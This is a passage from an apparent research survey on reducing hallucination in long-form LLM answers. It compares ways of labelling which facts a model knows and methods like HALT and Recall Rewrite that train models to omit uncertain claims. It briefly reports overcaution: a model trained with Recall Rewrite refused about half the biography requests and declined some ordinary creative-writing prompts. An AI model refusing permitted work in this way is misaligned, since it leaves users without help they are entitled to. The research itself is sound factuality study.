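Search made nine of the ten models worse. It overturned between 20% and 67% of each model's correct refusals and corrected only 4% to 17% of its failures. One question was which league Bo Jackson's current team plays in, although Jackson is a retired athlete. Without search, Kimi-K2.5 responded that he no longer plays. After seven searches, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated that as playing for them, and answered the question.

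Models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of the questions as though they were valid, while Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches on 55% without replying. When models did decline, they gave the right reason at least 85% of the time, so their main difficulty was deciding to decline.

Xie and colleagues turned off the models' thinking modes and didn't instruct them to abstain, so these scores may understate what the models can do. Nobody can resolve the broken links, so the test doesn't measure whether a model notices a gap in its own knowledge. It also gives no separate credit for the links a model does resolve. For example, "The competition is the Olympics, but nobody has chosen the 2050 host" passes, and so does a reply that says only that the host is unknown.

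### Known and unknown entities in one prompt

Comparisons have received the least attention, and closed-book experiments that put a known and an unknown entity in the same prompt appear to be rare. Despite its name, the MixedEntities task in *HalluLens* (2025) asks about only one entity per prompt, an invented species or medicine whose name mixes parts of real names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The right response is to decline the whole request.

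A direct test could ask a model for two architects' birth years, first separately and then in one prompt that asks who is older. If the model can reliably give only one of the years, a good reply to the combined prompt would include that year without guessing who is older. The results would show whether asking about both architects together makes the model withhold the year it can give or invent the other.

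To build such a test, a developer would first need to find out which entities each model knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) sorts thousands of sports players, films, cities and songs by asking a model about several attributes of each and checking its answers. For a player, these are birthplace, birth date and teams. Each entity gets only one label, which is too coarse for comparing ages, since a model may know a player's teams but not the birth date.

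## Deciding which individual facts a model knows

To train a model to keep the architect's profession and drop her awards, a developer first needs a label for each claim. The label depends both on whether the claim is true and on whether the model would make it again. Developers have four main ways to find out:

- **Reference check.** A checking model reads the claim alongside a trusted document and decides whether the document supports it.
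- **Agreement between samples.** The model writes several more biographies from the same prompt. The claim's score is the share of them that support it.
- **Short question.** A language model turns the claim into a question, such as "When was the architect born?", and the model being tested answers it several times.
- **Confidence.** The model rates the claim, or a small classifier predicts from the model's internal activity whether the claim is true.

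These methods can disagree about a single birth year. Suppose the architect was born in 1931.

| Case | Year in the biography | Reference check | Ten more biographies | Ten answers to the short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True by luck | 1931 | Supported | 1931 in three, other years in seven | 1931 in three, other years in seven |
| Known but misstated | 1934 | Not supported | 1934 in six, 1931 in four | 1931 in all ten |
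| Consistently wrong | 1934 | Not supported | 1934 in all ten | 1934 in all ten |

In the lucky case, checking only against a reference would keep the year even though the model usually gets it wrong. In the misstated case, it would remove a fact the model can supply when asked, so a better training target might correct the year instead. The consistent error gets the highest possible agreement score. The model's confidence in that error will often be high too, but confidence is harder to predict in the other two cases.

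A developer can separate the three cases by comparing the biography and the short answers with the reference. This works only if the reference check is accurate and the short questions measure what the model can do in a biography.

### Checking against a reference

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a typical check, in which a small model called MiniCheck compares a claim about a person with that person's Wikipedia page. The claim counts as supported if MiniCheck assigns a probability above 50% that the page supports it. On about 3,000 claims that people had labelled, MiniCheck was right 83% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o. It tends to reject true claims that are vague or need some reasoning to verify, and Wikipedia pages leave out many true facts.

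Even a perfect fact check would measure only whether a claim is true, not whether the model knows it. Suppose the model writes 1931 in half of its drafts and 1934 in the other half, and one of those years is correct. The check then keeps the year in half of the training examples, and each of those examples trains the model to state a year that it was guessing.

### Sampling more answers

Repeated sampling, which developers already use to label whole short questions, can also score the claims in a long answer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways to do this. They divide the process into three stages:

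1. Split the answer into claims or sentences.
2. Give each one a confidence score.
3. Combine the scores into one for the whole answer, usually by averaging them.

Labelling individual claims needs only the first two stages. The simplest method for the second is claim-response entailment, which compares each claim with other complete answers to the same prompt. If the model writes m more answers y₁, …, yₘ, the score of claim s is

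c(s) = (1/m) Σ pₑ(yⱼ, s)

where pₑ(yⱼ, s) is the probability, according to a model trained to compare texts, that answer yⱼ implies the claim. If three of ten further biographies clearly give 1931 and the others clearly don't, the score is about 0.3.

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They sampled ten extra answers per prompt and used Wikipedia to decide which claims were true. The table gives the range across the five models, using the best version of each method. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last column estimates the extra model calls needed for an answer with 25 claims in five sentences.

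| Method | What it compares | Biographies | Other topics | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response | Each claim with every extra answer | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph-based | Claims pooled from all answers, scored by their links to the answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Claim questions | Repeated answers to a question made from each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
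| Sentence-response | Each sentence with every extra answer | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Matched sentences | Each sentence with the most similar one in every extra answer | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |
| Sentence questions | Repeated answers to two questions made from each sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 | 65 |

Claim-response entailment had the best score in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. More complicated comparisons therefore gained almost nothing. Using more than five extra answers also made little difference.

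One weakness of entailment is that it counts an omission much like a contradiction. If five biographies give 1931 as the birth year and five give none, the claim scores about 0.5, whereas a score based on the absence of contradiction would be close to 1. Entailment nevertheless outperformed that alternative in all ten combinations, perhaps because models tend to leave out facts they are less likely to get right. But it still gives a low score to a well-known detail that the model rarely mentions.

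These scores are far from perfect, but filtering by them can still improve an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones and 23 false ones. Under the +2/−3 scoring, the total still rises from 60 to 75.

Claims were easier to score than sentences. On biographies, the best claim-level method for every model had a higher AUROC than the best sentence-level method for any model. This is partly because a sentence is correct only if everything in it is. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims passed the reference check but only 46% of sentences did. However, there are about five times as many claims to score as sentences.

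### Asking about one fact at a time

Claim questions gave poor results, even though asking directly about a fact seems the most natural way to test it. Bouchard and colleagues found that many claims are hard to turn into good questions. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor could become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" That question has several correct answers, including comedian and writer, so different answers needn't mean that any of them is wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but gives away the answer.

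A question about a birth year has only one correct answer, so it suits this method better. But a model may still give the right year in a short answer and the wrong one in a biography. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this with 600 topics and five questions about each. It asked 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, each question separately and then all five questions about a topic in one request.

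Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions than on the combined requests. Each model typically got 22–27% of the facts right in one format but wrong in the other. In the combined requests, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Some of that decline could be due to harder questions coming later. A model was also more likely to be right after several correct answers and less likely after several errors, although this may partly reflect how well it knew the topic.

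A short-question test can therefore label a birth year as known when the model often gets it wrong in a biography. The same problem could affect LoGU, in which Yang and colleagues use short questions to score a model's expressions of uncertainty.

We can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't know a fact, because a model can learn a fact but fail to retrieve it when a request takes a different form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training small models in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one model on a set of facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short commands. In the second stage, they trained both models on the same statements of new facts.

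The table shows how often each model then gave the right answer about the new facts. Neither model was trained on the list form or the statement ending in a colon.

| Request | Birth years: statements only | Birth years: five forms | Capitals: statements only | Capitals: five forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, as in training | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| List item ending in a colon, such as "- Capital of X:" | 34.4% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
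| Statement ending in a colon, such as "The capital of X:" | 52.2% | 98.9% | 20.0% | 99.6% |

Both models had learned the new facts about equally well, but the one trained only on statements often couldn't retrieve the facts in another form. Changing the end of a list item from a colon to "is" raised that model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. In a related experiment on capitals, training for four times as long didn't help with the list form at all.

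Jang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model's hidden state just before the answer, which is the numbers it computes internally at that point. When they replaced the hidden state from a failing list request with one from a successful statement, accuracy on capitals rose from 0% to 96%. The model must already have stored those facts, because the replacement worked almost as well when the hidden state came from a request about a different country.

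By the same logic, a model might state the architect's birth year correctly in a sentence but fail to give it when a test prompt ends in "Born:". A developer who used that prompt would label the year unknown and train the model to leave out a fact it could have given. The experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and facts taught under controlled conditions. The effect may be smaller for larger models trained to follow instructions, because they are trained on many more kinds of request.

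Recall still depends on context in much larger models. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia text up to that point, or the same text with a question at the end. For the fact to count as known, the model must also correctly answer four separate questions about it, two of which reverse the relation. For instance, one question might be "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and the reverse "Which band played its first gig at that club?" A biography may need the fact in only one direction, so this test could reject claims that a model can state correctly.

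The strongest models were only a few percentage points less likely to store obscure facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The label for whether a model knows a fact should therefore come from a test that resembles the intended use, including whether the model can reason first. For a biography, a developer could have the model continue its own draft several times from "She was born in" and compare the years it gives.

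### Reading confidence from words or internal states

Having a model evaluate its own claim takes less compute than sampling more biographies. In one common method, P(True), the model classifies the claim as true or false. The score is the probability of the word "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". In another method, the model outputs a confidence rating, for example from 1 to 5.

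Models can easily miss false claims this way. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models alter one detail in true sentences, then asked the same models whether the altered sentences contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, it caught fewer than 40% of those about people. These models are old and the errors were deliberate, so current models may do much better on their own mistakes. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, confidence ratings worked better than claim questions but worse than claim-response entailment.

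A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state and predicts whether a claim is true, so it doesn't rely on the model's statements about itself. Training it requires labeled examples, and it may work less well on unfamiliar subjects.

All these methods have trouble with errors that a model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each short question and separated errors that appeared every time from errors that varied. It then measured how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

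| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their perfect agreement. The other methods also did worse on these errors, even though the selection didn't build in their failure. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore be unable to detect a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

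A second model helps because different models usually repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Like a reference check, the second model provides outside evidence about whether the year is correct, but it doesn't show whether the first model knows the year.

### Filtering training data by truth or by belief

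A developer could filter training claims by whether they are true or by whether the model seems to believe them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares these two filters. The researchers had three models each write ten texts about every subject, then split the texts into claims. One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck found in Wikipedia. The other used a probe on the model's hidden state and kept the claims that the probe predicted were true. Another language model then combined the remaining claims into training texts. If no claims remained, the researchers used a refusal instead.

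The filters kept different numbers of claims, so the researchers matched the number of claims in each training text. The table shows the percentage of claims in the trained models' biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
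| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The probe's selections led to more accurate biographies than the Wikipedia filter's, even though Wikipedia did not support 14 to 21% of the claims in the probe-selected training data. The advantage was 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies, 6 to 8 on medical terms and 0 to 3 on plots of books and films.

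Kang and colleagues' account of how models learn from unfamiliar examples suggests a reason. If a model guesses the right birth year, the Wikipedia filter keeps that year and training encourages more guessing. A probe that detects the guess can remove it. The probe may keep a wrong year that the model is consistently confident in, but the model would probably have given that year anyway.

Vagueness may also explain part of the advantage. Only the probe accepted "Von Raumer died", about a German geologist, while only the Wikipedia filter accepted a claim about a professorship at the University of Halle. The probe's claims were shorter on average for every model and subject. Matching the number of claims doesn't remove this difference, and a model trained on vague claims may become more accurate by saying less in each claim.

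The results on short answers fit this explanation, since a trivia answer can rarely be vague. On TriviaQA, 72.9% of Mistral's answers were correct with the Wikipedia filter, compared with 71.0% with the probe. For Llama 2, the figures were 65.8% and 64.8%. The Mistral difference is well within the variation between training runs, so these results mainly show that the probe's advantage disappeared on short answers.

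The gains on biographies also came with a large loss of content. Before training, Mistral wrote about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 were correct. After training on the probe's selections, it wrote about 10 claims, with roughly 8 correct, and refused 29% of the requests. Two people rated the detail in 100 of these replies on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

The probe's measure of belief depends on outside truth, because the researchers trained the biography probes on claims about 250 other people, using MiniCheck's verdicts as labels. On Llama 2, the probe for claims taken from Wikipedia biographies failed, rejecting every claim. With this method a developer needs less reference text, but someone still has to check the probe.

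### When confidence is right only on average

Most of these experiments test whether true claims get higher scores than false ones. A rule such as "state a fact if it has at least a 60% chance of being right" also requires the scores to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are true.

Raw agreement scores can be far from calibrated. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, measured this on biographies of 8,541 people written by two 7-billion-parameter models. For each score p, they calculated the gap Δₚ between the share of claims that were true and the score itself, then averaged the squared gaps:

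ASCE = E[Δₚ²]

This error was 0.32 for Llama 2's agreement scores, or a typical gap of 57 percentage points. Liu and Wu then used some of the biographies to fit Platt scaling, a standard correction that maps each raw score to a probability. On other biographies, the error fell to 0.0002, or a typical gap of about 1.5 points.

That correction was accurate overall but not for every kind of person. Liu and Wu used attributes from Wikidata, a public database, to form 77 overlapping groups, such as men and women. In the worst group, the error after correction was 0.058, a typical gap of 24 points. A correction that took group membership into account reduced the worst error to 0.006, or about 8 points, so most of the original gap was probably real and not the kind of chance error that very small groups can produce.

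Suppose the model makes equally many claims about politicians and architects, and all of them have a corrected score of 0.7. If 85% of the claims about politicians are true but only 55% of those about architects are, the score is right on average. A threshold of 0.6 would keep all the claims, although under the +2/−3 scoring a claim about a politician gains 1.25 points on average and a claim about an architect loses 0.25.

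One version of the group-aware correction adds a term for each group to the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. Another repeatedly finds the group and score level with the largest error, weighted by the number of claims affected, and adjusts those scores. Both versions reduced the worst group's error for every model and all three kinds of confidence score: agreement, P(True) and the model's own ratings.

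Liu and Wu found the same problem when they set a threshold for an entire biography. They removed claims until the remaining ones should all be true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. This worked for the biographies as a whole, but within groups the actual rate missed the target by up to 10 percentage points on average. Taking groups into account helped, though less than it had for individual claims.

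These corrections require developers to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. The people in the study came from Google users' questions and the related Wikipedia articles, and all had Wikidata entries. An obscure architect with no entry would be hard to place in a group, and the scores for claims about her could be wrong in ways this data wouldn't reveal.

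## Training answers that leave out unknown facts

Once a developer has a label for each claim, the simplest training target is the same answer without the claims the model gets wrong. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer and colleagues build such targets from the model's own drafts:

1. **Draft an answer.** The pretrained model sees four example prompts with answers, then answers the training prompt.
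2. **Split it into fragments.** For a biography, a language model extracts the separate facts. Mathematical solutions and code split at natural boundaries such as line breaks.
3. **Check the fragments.** A larger model, Llama 3 405B, compares them with a reference, such as the person's Wikipedia article or a correct solution.
4. **Edit the answer.** HALT treats the facts in a biography as independent and deletes the wrong ones. In a solution where each step builds on the last, it finds the first error, deletes everything from there on and writes "Unsure from here".

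One example asks for the solutions of 4x² + 3x − 7 = 0. The draft puts the equation in standard form but gets the quadratic formula wrong, so the training answer keeps the first step and ends with "Unsure from here". A biography gets that phrase only if none of its facts were correct. The pretrained model then trains on the edited answers and needs no extra sampling or checking when it answers users.

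The checking model made few mistakes on biographies but more on programs. On 300 hand-labelled answers per task, it misjudged an average of 0.27 facts per biography, out of 9.6, and 1.14 lines per program, out of 7.9.

Treating biographical facts as independent is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then inserted a factual error into the first sentence and let the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence. The inserted errors changed details such as a birth date, so the result may not hold when a model confuses the architect with a namesake.

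### Choosing a worse or better draft

A developer can make HALT more or less cautious by changing which draft it edits. The model writes N drafts, and a program sorts them from least to most accurate. HALT then edits draft number

n* = ⌈αN⌉

With five drafts, α = 0.4 selects the second-worst, 0.6 the middle one and 0.8 the second-best. (This formula doesn't quite match the description of the experiments, in which the researchers discard the two worst drafts and choose among the other three.) A lower α leaves fewer facts in the target. For Saint Daniel the Stylite, the target has one fact at α = 0.4, three at 0.6 and four at 0.8.

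The effect is easiest to see for an answer with a single fact. At α = 0.4 the fact survives only if at least four of the five drafts get it right, whereas at α = 0.8 two are enough. If the drafts are independent, the chances of survival under the formula are:

| Chance of being right in one draft | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 53% | 84% | 97% |
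| 20% | 0.7% | 6% | 26% |

A low α therefore tests whether the model can repeat a fact. This test is weaker for biographies because HALT ranks each draft as a whole, and a poor draft can still contain a lucky guess about an award.

### What HALT gained and lost

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained four models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and coding. They also trained a control, RandomTrim, which shortens the training answers to the same length as HALT's regardless of what the model knows. Each cell below gives F1 against a full answer for ordinary fine-tuning, RandomTrim and HALT, in that order.

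| Model | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 / 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.30 / 0.08 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.26 / 0.12 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 / 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.12 / 0.28 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.25 / 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 / 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.44 |

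Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, HALT raised F1 in eight of the sixteen cases and lowered it in seven, for an average gain of about 0.01. Some of these differences are smaller than the reported spread between runs. On biographies, the two Llama models improved and the other two got worse.

The results look much better when recall is measured against the number of facts the original model could get right. On that measure, HALT raised F1 on biographies from 0.20–0.35 to 0.57–0.68. But full recall is easy to reach for the weaker models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B originally got only about 0.6 facts right per biography, so stating a single safe fact would often be enough.

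HALT's main benefit is control over precision, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call correctness. Changing α moved precision by about 17 percentage points for Llama-3-70B and 12 for Llama-3-8B. When they trained one Llama-3-70B model on all four tasks at α = 0.4, its precision was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture.

The paper gives three figures for the cautious model's recall, or completeness: 53% of the completeness of ordinary fine-tuning in the abstract, "51% completeness" in the introduction, and an average of 25% in the results section. These roughly agree if the first two are relative to ordinary fine-tuning and the third is the share of a full answer, which would put ordinary fine-tuning's recall at 47–49%. On this reading, the cautious model supplies about a quarter of a full answer, and the "51%" in the introduction is misleading because it is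 not described as relative.

As a rough estimate from these averages, for every 100 fragments that full answers need, ordinary fine-tuning would give about 48 correct and 46 wrong, while HALT would give 25 correct and 4 wrong. Under the +2/−3 scoring, HALT raises the total from about −42 points to +39. But it lowers F1 from about 0.49 to 0.39, so a developer who chose between the two models by F1 would reject HALT, even though it makes less than a tenth as many errors.

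A judge model compared Llama-3-70B trained with HALT at α = 0.6 against the base model on 578 prompts. Excluding ties, it chose the HALT-trained model's answer on 66% of the biographies but only 42–45% of the other prompts. A shorter biography is still useful, but a mathematical solution that stops halfway doesn't give the answer.

### Rewriting an answer from reliable reasoning

Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, the model can still consider doubtful facts while it reasons, but it learns to keep them out of the answer. They make the training data as follows:

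1. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning against search results. The sentence's score s is the share of its claims that the results support.
3. A sentence gets the tag "reliable" if s is at least a threshold τ, and "unreliable" otherwise. A third tag marks sentences with nothing to verify.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable sentences. It can soften or omit other content but must not add information.

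The model trains on about 5,000 examples made this way, each with the original reasoning, the tags and the rewritten answer. It then produces the tags itself when it answers new questions.

Luo and colleagues checked the rewriting on 1,000 examples. They found that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The average factuality score rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, but many errors remained in the training targets.

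One cause is that each tag covers a whole sentence. If the architect was born in 1931, two of the three claims in "She is a Portuguese architect born in 1934" are correct and s is 0.67. Luo and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.4, so the sentence counts as reliable, and they instruct GPT-5 to treat everything in it as correct. The wrong year can then end up in the training answer.

They recommend a threshold of 0.4 because F1 was highest at about 0.4 to 0.5. Their formula for choosing a threshold gives 0.4 when the penalty for an error is two-thirds of the reward for a correct fact. For the +2/−3 scoring, it gives 0.6, which lowered F1 in their tests.

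For smaller models, Luo and colleagues add a second stage called distillation, in which a larger model that has already learned the method acts as a teacher. The smaller model, the student, writes its own reasoning, tags and answer. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

L = E[Σₜ D_KL(p_student(· | x, z₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, z₍<ₜ₎))]

Here x is the question, z₍<ₜ₎ is what the student has written before token t, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct the mistakes the student actually makes.

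The table gives average scores out of 100 over the five sets of long factual questions. Each cell shows the score before training, after training on tagged reasoning and, for the three smaller models, after distillation.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 63.2 → 66.1 | 55.1 → 64.1 → 65.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 69.1 → 70.6 | 60.2 → 70.8 → 69.7 | 79.4 → 73.1 → 76.8 |
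| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 73.1 | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 64.4 → 65.1 | 56.4 → 65.3 → 64.1 | 63.2 → 69.2 → 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 71.8 | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 |

Every model's F1 improved, whereas training the same models to abstain from whole answers had lowered it. For the Qwen models, precision rose by at most 10 to 11 points, and distillation recovered much of the lost recall. For both Llama models, recall rose. Deleting claims can't raise recall, so these models must have learned to state more correct facts. Luo and colleagues first had to train the Llama models to reason before answering, which may explain part of the gain.

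Biographies remained difficult. Precision rose from 35.8 to 48.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 41.4 to 52.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of any model, but nearly half of Llama's biographical claims still lacked support. If all of those were wrong, Llama's biographical claims would average about −0.4 points each under the +2/−3 scoring, so it would score better by refusing every biography.

The Qwen models' answers also became 56–63% shorter, and the time to generate a full response fell by 21–37%. Recall fell much less than length, partly because supported claims beyond the target number K don't count toward VeriScore's recall.

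### Lucky guesses in the training data

A reference check leaves correct guesses in the training data. If the model has a 20% chance of naming an award correctly, the correct name will remain in about a fifth of the edited drafts.

Suppose the model can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones and learns to state each kind of fact as often as the edited drafts do. When it writes a new biography, it will name an award 20% of the time and be right in a fifth of those cases. For the architect's ten facts, it will state 5.2 correct facts and 1.3 wrong ones on average, for a score of 6.5 points. That is better than the 2.5 points for the full biography but worse than the 8.5 for the best seven facts. A model that could partly distinguish good guesses from bad ones would score higher.

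*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes most lucky guesses. The method, Recall Rewrite, starts with a human-written answer and makes five questions from each claim. The model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the human-written answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

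If the answers are independent and every wrong answer contradicts the claim, a fact with a 95% chance of being right passes this test 99% of the time. A fact with a 70% chance passes 48% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes less than 0.1% of the time.

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with other ways of preparing about 3,500 training examples. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on 500 biography requests.

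| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unedited | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Model's drafts, unedited | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Model's drafts, keeping claims that Wikipedia supports | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Human-written, keeping claims the model finds probable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Human-written, keeping claims the model recalls (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

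These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 with unedited human answers to 5,000 with the Wikipedia filter and 2,000 with Recall Rewrite. But Recall Rewrite also halved the number of supported claims, and although it labels individual claims, the model trained with it refused about half the requests entirely.

Most of those refusals were about people for whom the ordinarily trained model made things up. But some refusals had nothing to do with missing knowledge. On an instruction-following test, the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative-writing tasks.

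The filter based on probability removed claims to which the model assigned low probability in context. It lost far fewer supported claims, keeping almost as many as ordinary training, and reduced unsupported ones by about a third. It may be the better choice for a reader who wants as many correct facts as possible.

Comparing the Wikipedia filter with Recall Rewrite doesn't isolate the effect of lucky guesses, because one method starts with the model's drafts and the other with human-written answers. They also use different models for rewriting. A cleaner test would apply both filters to the same drafts, with equal numbers of claims and refusals left in the training data.

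### Learning to write less

A model trained on shortened answers could become more accurate just by writing less. Zhao and colleagues showed that shorter answers can be more accurate even without any training. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The error rate was about 40% lower in the shorter biographies.

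Their explanation is that the model states its most reliable facts first and runs out of them as the text gets longer. Any training that shortens biographies could therefore make them more accurate, even if the model learns nothing new about which facts it knows.

RandomTrim is HALT's control for this possibility. Its F1 was lower than HALT's for all four models on biographies, and in fourteen of the sixteen cases overall. On medical questions the two were about equal, so those scores provide little evidence that choosing fragments by what the model knows made a difference.

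F1 isn't the best measure for this comparison, though, because RandomTrim often covered less than 5% of a full biography, which gives it a very low F1 whatever its precision. A stronger test would compare the number of wrong facts in HALT's biographies with the number in control biographies that contain as many facts.

Luo and colleagues didn't include a control trained on randomly shortened answers, but they did train models on the rewritten answers without the reliability tags, which is a partial substitute. Without the tags, average F1 for Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5 to 69.7, compared with 73.1 for the full method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 61.5 to 67.8, compared with 71.8. Shorter answers can't account for the additional gain from the tags, though they may account for some of the gain without them.

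The models also used the tags when writing their answers. Changing "unreliable" tags to "reliable" made the answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

The best evidence that brevity is not the whole explanation comes from Becker and colleagues, who trained three versions of Qwen3 4B on the same prompts. Each training set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in the share of factual claims that the model knew.

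| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The most accurate model had trained on the longest answers, so its accuracy can't have come from training on short ones. When it did write a biography, it made about 18 checkable claims, compared with 19 for the model trained only on unknown claims. Part of its advantage still came from refusing to write about the more obscure people. Removing only some of the unknown claims hardly helped, since the share of supported claims was almost the same at 50% as at 0%.

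### What the reader can't see

A reader can't tell from an edited biography that anything is missing. If it gives the architect's profession, country and education but no awards, the reader may conclude that she never won any. As with incomplete lists, precision and recall don't reward a warning such as "I'm not sure which awards she won".

HALT's "Unsure from here" solves this problem when a solution breaks off partway, but not when a biography keeps at least one correct fact. Calibration-Aware Generation puts its tags in the reasoning, which many products hide from users. GPT-5 can soften a doubtful claim instead of deleting it, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often it does.

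None of these experiments tested what readers conclude from an omission. Researchers could give one group of readers the shortened biography and another group the same text with a note that information about awards is missing, then ask both whether the architect had won any. They could also count how often a model's answer mentions a gap when the user asks specifically about awards.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a variant of HALT that marks the first wrong fragment and everything after it as "Unsure" instead of deleting them. They used Llama-3-70B on mathematics, medicine and coding. Precision on the unmarked fragments improved about as much as with ordinary HALT, and recall on the whole text, ignoring the marks, was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A programmer could therefore get a complete draft and see which lines to check first. They didn't try the variant on biographies,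 because a model could add any number of uncertain statements about a person.

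## Training answers that say which details are uncertain

A model that omits a detail from a biography without saying so can leave a false impression. Writing "I'm not sure which awards she won" avoids this. To train a model to write such sentences, a developer has to decide which claims to flag as uncertain, how many flags to allow and where to put them.

### How LoGU makes its training answers

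LoGU, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, puts flags inside the text. It starts with answers from the model they want to train and uses GPT-4o as a helper:

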